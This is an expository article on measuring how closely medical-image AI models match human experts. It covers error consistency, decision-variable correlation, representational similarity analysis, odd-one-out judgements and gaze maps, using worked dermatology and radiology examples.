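Until recently, researchers often reported error consistency as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues provided a margin of error and a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. Suppose one judge copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. For example, kappa would be 0.31 if one judge copied 31 per cent of the other's outcomes.

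When the two accuracies differ, the share of outcomes copied depends on who we assume is copying whom. In the running example, the model's record is what we would expect if it copied 44 per cent of the dermatologist's outcomes and was right 72 per cent of the time on the rest. If we assume the dermatologist copied the model, the share is 25 per cent. The ambiguity disappears when the people are right on exactly half the images, because kappa then equals the share a model copies from them, whatever the model's accuracy.

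Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap to find the margin of error. For the running example, this means drawing 200 lesions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputing kappa. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. A standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.47 here, so the data are consistent with anything from slight to fairly strong overlap. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images, which is about the size of the difference that earlier studies had reported between people and machines.

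Klein and colleagues then re-examined a well-known comparison of 52 models with lay observers. People still agreed more with one another than with any model, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, any of the top ten models on error consistency could have been second best.

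They advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each judge, on images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75 per cent and no higher than 90. When accuracy is nearly perfect, the score depends on a few errors, and some bootstrap samples contain no errors by one of the judges, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The students in *LAION-C* gave 600 answers each. For doctors, 1,000 cases is a lot of reading, and recruiting more doctors to read fewer cases doesn't solve the problem, because the result would still depend on which cases were in the set.

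### Why the images should be equally hard

Mixing easy and hard images can produce apparent error consistency even when the judges' errors are independent at each level of difficulty. Suppose 100 of our photographs are sharp and 100 are badly out of focus. The dermatologist and the model are each right on 95 per cent of the sharp ones and 55 per cent of the blurred ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Kappa is then zero for each group. But over all 200 images, both judges have an accuracy of 75 per cent, expected agreement is 0.625, observed agreement is 0.705, and kappa is 0.21. Kappa is positive only because both judges find blurred photographs harder, as almost any observer would.

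Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose sorting images by how hard people find them. They worked with existing answers from lay observers to photographs with many kinds and degrees of distortion. The setting on a blur filter can't be compared with the setting on a contrast filter, so they put all distortions on one scale:

Δ = (mean on distorted images − mean on clean images) / spread on clean images

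The means and the spread come from people's accuracies, converted to log-odds. The distortions fell into four groups: barely harder than clean images, moderately harder, much harder, and so extreme that people were guessing. The last group is useless for measuring alignment because guesses have no consistent pattern for a model to match.

Which models looked most human-like depended on how hard the images were. Xu, Dickens and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same images. On moderately hard images, convolutional networks scored higher than vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On much harder images the order reversed, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' error consistency was close to zero. Models trained on both images and text did well in both groups. A study that pooled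 all the images could have favoured either design, depending on how many hard ones it included.

For medical images, the scale could be the share of a separate panel that gets each case right. The reference label alone isn't enough, because the biopsy studies showed that some cases within a category are much harder than others.

### Measuring how close a decision was

Error consistency doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a near miss, or a careless slip from a real difference between judges. Since experts don't always repeat their own diagnoses, two dermatologists with identical strategies would still have a kappa below 1. Most image classifiers, by contrast, give the same answer for the same image every time.

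*Decision-margin consistency* uses signal detection theory, which assumes that a judge answers yes or no by comparing a continuous signal with a threshold. The margin is the distance between the signal and the threshold, and noise is more likely to flip an answer when the margin is small. The method compares two judges' margins, correcting for noise in human responses, to estimate whether they find the same images hard. On existing image-categorisation data, this greatly increased the measured agreement among people but only modestly increased that between people and models, so noise had made the gap between the two look smaller than it was.

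Decision variable correlation, the method of Qian and colleagues, reads the signal from inside each system. For two categories, say cars and planes, it works as follows:

1. Find the direction in the system's representation that best separates cars from planes.
2. Measure how far along that direction each image lies. This is its decision variable, and images near the midpoint are the uncertain ones.
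3. Correlate the decision variables of two systems over the images of one category, then average over categories and pairs of categories.
4. Correct for measurement noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into halves and checking how well the halves agree.

Moving a system's threshold changes its answers but not its decision variables, so a shared preference for one answer doesn't affect the correlation. When Qian and colleagues simulated two judges with the same growing bias towards one category, kappa changed considerably but the correlation stayed the same.

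They applied the method to brain recordings from two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of objects. The monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.29, on average, with those of 43 networks. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs correlated less with the monkeys, and training on larger datasets did not raise the correlation. Two monkeys are a small sample, and they viewed the images without having to classify them.

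In the running example, the dermatologists' suspicion ratings from 0 to 100 could take the place of recordings from individual neurons. We would correlate the model's melanoma scores with a dermatologist's ratings over the 60 melanomas and, separately, over the 140 moles. Any two competent judges will rate melanomas higher than moles, so a correlation over all 200 lesions would partly measure this shared ability to tell them apart.

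### Which wrong answer did they give?

When there are more than two categories, two judges can both mislabel an image but give it different wrong labels. Xu and colleagues introduced two measures of this in 2025. One of them, misclassification agreement, is Cohen's kappa on the labels, restricted to images that both judges got wrong. Suppose the lesions belonged to eight diagnostic classes, and the model and a dermatologist were both wrong on 50 of them. If they chose the same wrong diagnosis for 30 of those 50, and 20 matches were expected by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33.

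Class-level error similarity compares how two judges' errors are spread over the wrong labels for each true class, for example whether missed melanomas are mostly labelled as moles or as harmless age spots. The judges do not need to see the same images. The measure adds up the differences between these distributions, weighted by the number of errors, and converts the total D into a similarity of 1 / (1 + D). Because the weights are raw counts, a larger test set gives a lower similarity for the same pattern of errors, so scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

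In tests on lay observers and networks, error consistency and misclassification agreement often gave different results. On heavily distorted images, many pairs failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. Where accuracy was high, some pairs both failed on only a few images but gave the same wrong answer on those. Misclassification agreement is unreliable when accuracy is high because it is calculated from only a handful of images.

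With only two categories, each case has just one possible wrong answer, but we can still ask whether most errors are missed disease or false alarms. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, reports 319 mammogram readings on which consultant radiologists and an AI system disagreed. The consultants were wrong in 174 of these, and 157 of their errors were missed cancers. The AI system was wrong in the other 145, with 66 missed cancers and 79 false alarms.

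In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, seven of the radiologists' eight errors overstated how far a tumour had grown through the bowel wall, compared with four of the model's nine. The radiologists erred more on the side of caution, but with so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. Such tendencies may also reflect decision thresholds more than perception.

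### Error consistency in medical readers

Few studies of doctors seem to report error consistency, but some publish the counts needed to calculate it. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis* compared a model with five radiologists who averaged eight years' experience. One task was to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 100 chest scans. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

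| Radiologist | Both right | Only model right | Only radiologist right | Both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 81 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 85 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 82 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 80 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0.10 |

The average is about 0.1, and on 50 scans of influenza or COVID-19 it was 0.02. These values resemble the early results with lay observers, but they are sensitive to small changes in the counts. The model made seven errors on the 100 scans, and if radiologist 1 had shared one more of them, with both accuracies unchanged, the score would have risen from 0.06 to 0.21. The counts also don't compare the radiologists with one another, so we can't tell whether two radiologists would have scored any higher.

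A pilot study of 30 mammograms, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, found that most readers failed on six cases and the model did poorly on seven, with only one case in common. That is close to the 1.4 shared cases we would expect if the errors were unrelated, and 30 cases are too few to say more.

Networks also resembled one another in a pathology study. *Identification of misdiagnosis by deep neural networks on a histopathologic review* had 15 experienced pathologists and 18 networks examine 160 lymph-node sections for the spread of breast cancer. The networks repeatedly failed on the same sections, including some that the pathologists seldom got wrong. However, all 18 networks were variants of three designs, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

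In the skin-lesion study by Cino and colleagues, by contrast, dermatologists did far worse on images that every network had misclassified than on images that every network had classified correctly, so people and networks must have found some of the same lesions hard. The study left out images that only some networks had classified correctly, which probably makes the overlap look stronger than it would in an ordinary set.

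A better test is possible with existing data. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used diagnoses of 100 dermatoscope images by 157 dermatologists and of 100 ordinary photographs by 145 dermatologists. It computed Cohen's kappa between dermatologists and between each dermatologist and a network. Panels of that size would be enough to estimate precisely how hard each lesion is for dermatologists, but with only 100 images in each set, comparisons between models would have wide margins of error.

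### What follows from shared errors

Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for two judges to have the same strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same list. In practice, low error consistency is good evidence of different strategies only if the judges are about equally accurate, there are many images, and error consistency is clearly higher between two experts than between the experts and the model.

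High error consistency has several possible causes besides a shared strategy. The images may lack the information needed for a correct diagnosis. The reference label may be wrong, in which case every judge who gives the correct diagnosis is counted as making the same error. Or the model may have learned the experts' mistakes from its training labels.

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* demonstrates this last possibility. Researchers trained one network on dermatologists' majority diagnoses and another on biopsy results. The network trained on dermatologists' diagnoses was 75.0 per cent accurate when tested against dermatologists' labels, but only 64.2 per cent accurate against biopsy labels. The one trained on biopsy results was 73.8 per cent accurate against biopsy labels. The first network had apparently learned some of the dermatologists' systematic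 errors, and it could have done so using image features quite different from the ones they use. We therefore need to know who labelled the training images before we can interpret a high error consistency.

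## Do the model and the experts find the same images alike?

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer was right. If a model and a dermatologist both correctly call a lesion a mole, they count as agreeing, even if the dermatologist thought it looked almost exactly like a melanoma and the model placed it among the most ordinary moles. Similarity judgements can reveal such differences, and they don't require a reference label. Nearly all the large studies used lay people and everyday photographs, and there is little evidence from doctors.

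### Collecting similarity judgements

The simplest method is to show people two images and ask them to rate how similar they are. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) showed students pairs of skin lesions for four seconds and had them rate each pair from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). Ratings are easy to average, but people use scales differently, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of images. The 200 lesions in the running example form 19,900 pairs.

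In an arrangement task, people move images around a screen until similar ones are close together, and researchers measure the distances between them. One arrangement covers many pairs. But a screen has only two dimensions, so someone who wants to place a lesion near one image because they share a colour and near another because they share a shape may have to compromise.

In an odd-one-out task, people judge similarity without a rating scale. They see three images and choose the one that differs most from the other two, which count as the most similar pair. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people choose neither as the odd one out, across many different third images. The largest collection of such judgements, THINGS, contains about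 4.7 million choices by lay people among photographs of 1,854 objects. That is less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

Researchers can measure how similar two images are to a model without asking questions. They run each image through the network, record its representation as a list of numbers, and calculate the distance between the lists for each pair of images. A common measure of distance is one minus the correlation between the two lists.

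### Comparing two distance tables

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by correlating their tables of distances between the same images. Take four lesions from the running example: two melanomas (M1 and M2), a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma (L), and an ordinary pale mole (N). Suppose the dermatologists rate how different each pair looks on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average ratings are as follows.

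| Dermatologists | M1 | M2 | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| M2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| L | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| N | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The distances between the model's representations of the same lesions are:

| Model | M1 | M2 | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| M2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| L | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| N | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

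The two tables use different scales, so we compare only the order of the distances. Each table contains six different pairs, which we rank from closest to farthest.

| Pair | Dermatologists' rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M1 and L | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| M2 and L | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| L and N | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| M1 and N | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| M2 and N | 6 | 6 | 0 |

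The squared differences add up to 12. For n pairs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. Most of the disagreement comes from one pair. The model places the look-alike next to the other mole, while the dermatologists place it next to the melanomas.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use the same procedure on a larger scale. Each layer of a network has its own representation, so they also have to choose which layer to compare. They choose the layer with the best score on 370 objects and report the correlation on the other 1,484, because the score on the objects used to choose the layer would be too high. To find the margin of error, they resample objects instead of pairs, because each object affects many distances.

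### Scoring odd-one-out choices

The same distances also give the model's odd-one-out choices. In each triplet, the odd one out is the image that isn't in the closest pair. The four lesions form four triplets, and the model's choices match the dermatologists' on the two that contain both melanomas. In the other two (M1, L and N, and M2, L and N), the odd one out is the pale mole by the dermatologists' distances and the melanoma by the model's.

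Now suppose the model also matches them on 50 per cent of several thousand triplets drawn from all 200 lesions. Random guessing would match 33 per cent, and experts agree with each other on 67 per cent. The model's share of the attainable distance above chance is then

(model − chance) / (experts − chance) = (50 − 33) / (67 − 33) = 0.5

so the model is about halfway from guessing to the level of agreement among experts. Lay people agree with one another about as often as the experts in this example. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used answers from 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 THINGS triplets. On average, a person's choice matched the most common choice among the other 29 in 67.8 per cent of cases. As with error consistency, a model can score higher than people do with one another.

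To take account of near ties, researchers turn similarities into probabilities. If S is the similarity of two images, the probability that image a is the odd one out among a, b and c is

p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The constant T controls how strongly the model favours one choice over the others. For M1, L and N, if similarity is one minus the model's distance and T is 0.5, the model would pick the melanoma 62 per cent of the time, the pale mole 23 per cent and the look-alike 15 per cent. A smaller T would make the melanoma an almost certain choice.

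Neither the correlation nor the odd-one-out score explains why two systems differ. To look for reasons, Mahner and colleagues simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier, and found that about 70 properties were enough to predict them. A set of about the same size was enough for the human choices in THINGS. Human choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether something was food or a tool, while the network's depended more on visual properties such as roundness or greenness. Four other networks had a similar visual bias.

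### Bringing networks closer to lay people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a study published in *Nature*, retrained networks to organise images more as people do. They argue that networks capture similarities between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, but represent broader relationships poorly. In one standard classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. The method has four steps:

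1. Choose a large image-and-text network as a "teacher" and fit a transformation of its representations so that they predict the human choices in THINGS. The preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), gives this as x′ = Wx + b, where x is the original list of numbers, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. The fit also takes account of how uncertain people's choices were, and a penalty limits how much it can rearrange the original representation.
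2. Run the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, through the teacher and sort them into clusters. Form triplets from two images in one cluster and one image in another.
3. Use the teacher to choose the odd one out in each triplet, which provides a practically unlimited supply of simulated human judgements.
4. Retrain other networks, the "students", until their similarities give roughly the same probabilities as the teacher's.

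The teacher matched 61.7 per cent of human choices on new THINGS triplets. The human ceiling was 66.7 per cent, so the teacher covered 85 per cent of the distance from chance to that ceiling. To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The figures are percentages of triplets.

| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Networks before | Networks after |
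|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Within one category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| At the boundary of a category | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 |

Before retraining, the worst network was barely better than guessing on triplets of images from broadly different categories. After retraining, every network matched the majority choice on these triplets more often than people matched one another. On triplets from within a single category, retraining helped the weaker networks but did not raise the best score. Diagnosis is more like the single-category task, because a dermatologist has to compare brown spots with other brown spots. The large gains on broad categories are therefore a poor guide to how much retraining would help a skin classifier.

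Training can bring a network closer to human similarity judgements without using any of those judgements. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as eight classes instead of the usual 1,000. To define the eight classes, they found the three directions in which the representations of CLIP, an image-and-caption network like OpenCLIP, varied most. They then split the photographs at the median along each direction, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. Apart from the labels, they trained the eight-class and 1,000-class networks in the same way.

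The eight-class network matched lay similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network for 82 per cent of the objects in THINGS. Its overall correlation was also higher than that of every pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance. Training on coarse classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1 per cent of the training set, still produced a better match than training on 1,000 classes with the full set.

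The choice of classes matters, because networks trained on groups based on raw pixel values did much worse. Eight hand-made classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat the 1,000 classes, though by less than the groups derived from CLIP did. As in the *Nature* study, the improvement seems to come from separating broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

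### The other images in view

A single table of distances gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, whatever else is in view. Psychologists have doubted this approach since the 1970s, when Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances can predict human judgements well if each dimension is weighted according to context.

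Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model along these lines. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which lay people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each containing the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones, with the central photograph as context. Their model turns the context image into a table of weights that sets how much each property of the representations counts towards similarity.

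One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model chose the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When the context was a deer, people chose the canoe, and so did the context-sensitive model. Across six networks, including three that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already retrained, using the context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a fitted model that ignored it.

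Context probably matters in medicine too. A slightly irregular mole may stand out among regular moles but look unremarkable among melanomas. A panel's similarity judgements may therefore depend on which other lesions the researchers include, and two studies of the same model could get different scores for that reason alone.

### How training changes what looks alike

Years of learning to classify images affect which ones look alike to experts. Jacoby and Kellman measured the early stages of this change in undergraduates with no medical training. The students first rated the similarity of pairs of skin lesions drawn from ten types. They then completed 500 training trials over two sessions, two days apart. In each trial, they saw two lesions, picked the one that matched a named diagnosis and learned the correct answer. Afterwards they rated the same pairs again. The final sample was the 31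 students who passed the attention checks and learned enough from the training.

Accuracy on new images rose from 17 to 73 per cent. The average similarity of lesions with the same diagnosis rose from 5.57 to 6.23, and that of lesions with different diagnoses fell from 4.24 to 3.97. The change varied widely by diagnosis. Haemangiomas (harmless growths of blood vessels) became 2.21 points more alike, while basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer) became slightly less alike.

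The students might have remembered the names and given higher ratings to lesions with the same name. Jacoby and Kellman checked this with diagnoses whose names overlap, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If shared names raised the ratings, the rated similarity of these pairs should have increased. Instead, it fell by 0.25 points, almost as much as the 0.27 for other pairs. This makes it unlikely that the students were just matching names, though they could still have used the diagnoses themselves when rating.

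After training, the students still found some lesions with different diagnoses alike. Lentigo maligna melanoma, a melanoma of sun-damaged skin, can look like solar lentigo, a harmless sun spot. The students gave pairs with one of each an average similarity rating of 6.35, compared with 5.22 for pairs of two such melanomas. Each average comes from only three pairs of images, but the results suggest that people can learn to tell two diagnoses apart and still see that the lesions look alike.

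Training a network on diagnoses may have a different effect. The training penalises wrong labels, and a network can reduce the penalty by moving images with the same label together and images with different labels apart. Keeping a harmless look-alike near the melanomas it resembles does not reduce the penalty. When Mehta and Bonner trained a network on four coarse classes, the classes occupied separate regions of its representation, although they had overlapped in the network that defined them. This effect would explain why the model puts L next to N in the four-lesion example. The dermatologists also know that L is harmless, but they were asked how different the lesions look. If they had been asked about clinical similarity, their answer might have been closer to the model's.

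Training on labels also leaves much of a network's arrangement of images undetermined. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained pairs of networks on chest X-rays that differed only in their random starting conditions. For each X-ray, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Networks trained on labelled findings shared only 6 to 10 per cent of neighbours. Those trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image or matching X-rays with their reports, shared 41 to 80 per cent. Yet the label-trained networks were among the more accurate, so networks can learn the diagnoses without placing the same patients' images close together.

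The better arrangement depends on the purpose. A model that assigns labels only needs to separate the classes. A doctor who uses the model to search for similar past cases may want to see look-alikes with a different diagnosis, since those are most likely to cause a mistake.

### What radiologists and pathologists have judged

Few studies compare doctors' similarity judgements with a model's. The most direct test is in the same study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. Radiologists chose which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a reference chest X-ray. Two radiologists made the same choice in 73 of 100 cases, a kappa of 0.459. Eighteen publicly available networks matched one radiologist's choices in 42.7 to 51.3 per cent of 300 cases, and none did significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

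Even the best network's agreement with the radiologists was only 1.3 percentage points above chance, about 6 per cent of the 23 points by which the radiologists' agreement with each other exceeded chance. With 300 cases, the margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so the true share could be as high as about 30 per cent, which is still well short of the radiologists' level. The radiologists agreed with each other well above chance, so the question must have had some meaning.

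The networks' distances seem to have reflected other properties of the X-rays, since whether two images were neighbours depended more on their source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. At least one of the networks, RAD-DINO, did encode information about the findings, but that information had little influence on the overall distances. A simple classifier fitted to RAD-DINO's representations detected fluid around the lungs with an area under the curve of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

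Pathologists and networks agreed much better when comparing altered versions of the same image. In *HistoFID* (2026), two pathologists ranked versions of tissue images with different staining, focus or compression by their similarity to the original. The pathologists' ranking correlated at 0.96 with a ranking by distance between network representations, and the version they found most similar was also the closest by network distance in 86 per cent of cases. These judgements concern image quality, so the agreement doesn't show that pathologists and networks find the same diseases alike.

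For skin lesions, the available similarity judgements come from novices. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, 112 people recruited online judged the similarity of 237 lesions, about half of them melanomas. The researchers converted the judgements into a three-dimensional map, in which melanomas and harmless lesions overlapped heavily. There seems to be no comparable map from dermatologists, which would show whether experts see the two groups as more distinct.

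*An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a new database that may help with tissue images. People and commercial AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, picked the odd one out from sets of three microscope images. The AI systems also explained their choices. The images in each set show the same disease, different diseases of the same tissue, or different tissues and diseases, so researchers can measure how much context affects the choices. When Del Sordo and colleagues presented the database in May 2026, they did not report results or say whether the human participants were pathologists.

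### Can a fitted score identify the right model?

A network may encode information that the unfitted distances don't reflect, so many researchers first fit a transformation of its representations to human judgements, as in the first step of the *Nature* study. They then measure how well the transformed representations predict new judgements. The main objection is that a good fit may reveal little about how the original network arranged the images.

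Suppose two networks encode each lesion by two numbers, one for its pigment and one for the amount of hair in the photograph. In the first network, hair accounts for most of the distance between lesions, and in the second, pigment does. If dermatologists ignore hair, fitting the networks to their judgments will shrink the hair number to almost nothing in both and rescale the pigment number. The two networks will then give the same distances and the same score, although the first grouped lesions mainly by hair before the fit. Real networks have far more numbers to adjust, and a full transformation of 1,000 numbers has a million weights.

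Avitan and Golan tested how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. In a model-recovery test, researchers generate artificial answers from a known model and check whether their method identifies that model as the source. The test had five steps:

1. They fitted each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices in THINGS.
2. They set the constant T in each network so that its simulated answers were as variable as those of real people.
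3. They used one network to generate odd-one-out choices, as if it were the human participants.
4. They fitted all 20 original networks to these artificial choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and tested their predictions on new images.
5. They recorded whether the generating network predicted the choices best, and repeated the test with each network as the source and with 30 different samples of images.

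With a few thousand triplets, the method identified the right network less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 triplets it was right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it was right less than 80 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to about 70 per cent when Avitan and Golan added ten more networks. The method often chose one version of CLIP when another network had generated the data, so its mistakes were not random.

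Reducing every network's representation to 500 numbers, so that none could gain an advantage from having more weights to fit, didn't improve the results. The method tended to fail when fitting had greatly rearranged the generating network's original distances, and when the fitted representation still varied in many independent directions. Restricting the fit made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. With real human data and the most flexible fit, several networks came close to the human ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

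The simulation was easier than a real study in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate network is a human visual system. The results apply to odd-one-out choices and this set of networks, and the exact percentages would differ for other tasks or networks.

The number of judgements needed is a serious obstacle for medical studies. At ten seconds per triplet, 100,000 choices would take about 278 hours of expert time, and even that many choices identified the right network less than half the time. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the candidate models disagree, which would make each judgement more informative. In the running example, triplets with a look-alike mole would distinguish the models better than triplets of two obvious melanomas and a pale mole.

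### Similarity indices can disagree

Unfitted comparisons can rank models differently depending on the formula. Representational similarity analysis counts every pair of images, and most pairs are far apart. If each of our 200 lesions has ten nearest neighbours, at most 2,000 of the 19,900 pairs are close. Two models can therefore agree on the broad layout while disagreeing about which lesions are most alike.

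In *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025), several pathology networks looked fairly similar on indices that use all the distances, but their nearest neighbours overlapped by less than 20 per cent on average. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ranked 153 pairs of networks by shared neighbours and by each of four indices based on the overall layout, including representational similarity analysis. The shared-neighbour ranking's correlation with the other four was between −0.02 and 0.87, depending on the index and the type of medical image.

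Networks trained in similar ways can also differ. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), Virchow2 and UNI2 were the two of six pathology networks least similar to the others, with average correlations of about 0.42. Virchow2 was least similar to UNI2, although both were trained with the same general procedure. These studies compare models only with one another, so they cannot show which index best reflects what pathologists see. Shared neighbours are probably the more relevant measure for finding similar past cases, since a doctor will look at only the first few results.

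### The case for fitting anyway

Defenders of fitted transformations can reply that they often want to build a better model and don't need to know which existing one was most human-like before fitting. Avitan and Golan accept that accurate prediction can be useful whatever the mechanism. They also see good reasons for some fitting, since a network could process images much as people do but weight the images' properties differently, just as individual people differ from one another in how they weight them.

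In the *Nature* study, Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the student networks themselves, so the networks' success does not depend on fitting a new transformation for each test. Retraining also improved the students' predictions of similarity ratings and arrangements from other experiments. On triplets of broadly different categories, the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.5. When the researchers selected cases where a retrained network and a comparison network disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one.

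Retraining also helped with ordinary classification. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs chosen because they mislead networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. A transformation that only imitated the answers in THINGS would be unlikely to produce all these gains.

This reply convincingly defends the retrained networks, at least for everyday photographs, but it does not justify using fitted scores to rank the original networks. Someone auditing a skin classifier wants to know which lesions the classifier treats as similar now, and a transformation fitted to dermatologists' judgements could remove the reliance on hair or ink that the audit was meant to find.

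## Does the model look where the experts look?

Researchers can check for shortcuts such as ink or rulers by comparing a model's heat map with a record of where experts looked or what they outlined. Most of the expert evidence comes from radiologists reading chest X-rays, while the largest comparison of models uses everyday photographs.

### Gaze and drawn regions

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze pauses on an image and for how long. Researchers call these pauses fixations and their sequence a scanpath. To make a map, they weight each fixation by its duration and blur the result, so that areas the person looked at for longer appear brighter. Researchers can instead ask experts to mark the finding itself with an outline, a box or an ellipse.

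A scanpath includes the search, during which a radiologist who has not yet noticed anything sweeps across the lungs, heart and ribs and spends much of the time on areas that turn out to be normal. A drawn region shows only what the expert finally recognised. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists drew boxes around the signs of cancer in 856 cases. They knew that every case contained a cancer and could consult the pathology reports. Their boxes show where the cancers were, but little about how a radiologist would have found them.

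Looking at an area is also different from using it. A radiologist may check a shadow and dismiss it, or look straight at a small tumour without recognising it. An area can also contribute to a diagnosis without being part of the finding. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes radiologists who see a cloudy area at the base of the left lung and then look at the same place on the right for comparison. An expert outlining the finding would leave out the healthy right lung, so a model that made the same comparison would score lower against the drawn region but could score higher against a gaze map.

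A conventional classifier processes the whole image at once rather than searching it, so much of a scanpath has no counterpart in the model. The drawn region is therefore a fairer standard than the scanpath for most purposes.

### Which fixations belong to which finding?

A chest X-ray often shows several findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung, and a single scanpath covers them all. REFLACX, a public collection of chest X-ray readings, has the data needed to divide a scanpath by finding. Radiologists dictated their reports while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and the collection also includes ellipses that mark each finding. People tend to look at a thing shortly before they name it, so earlier researchers assigned to each finding the fixations made from 1.5 seconds before the sentence that mentions it.

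Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, compared several ways of doing this on 987 findings from 398 patients. They built a map for each finding and calculated the hit rate, the share of maps whose peak fell inside the ellipses.

| What the map used | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The whole scanpath | 0.406 |
| The finding's usual location, without gaze | 0.504 |
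| Gaze from 1.5 seconds before the sentence to its end | 0.621 |
| Usual location, words such as "left", and gaze from 3 seconds before | 0.789 |
| Gaze with learned weights for each fixation | 0.825 |

At least one fixation fell inside the ellipses in 99.5 per cent of cases, so the radiologists had looked at nearly everything they reported. The whole scanpath, typically 114 fixations, scored badly because it included everywhere else they had looked.

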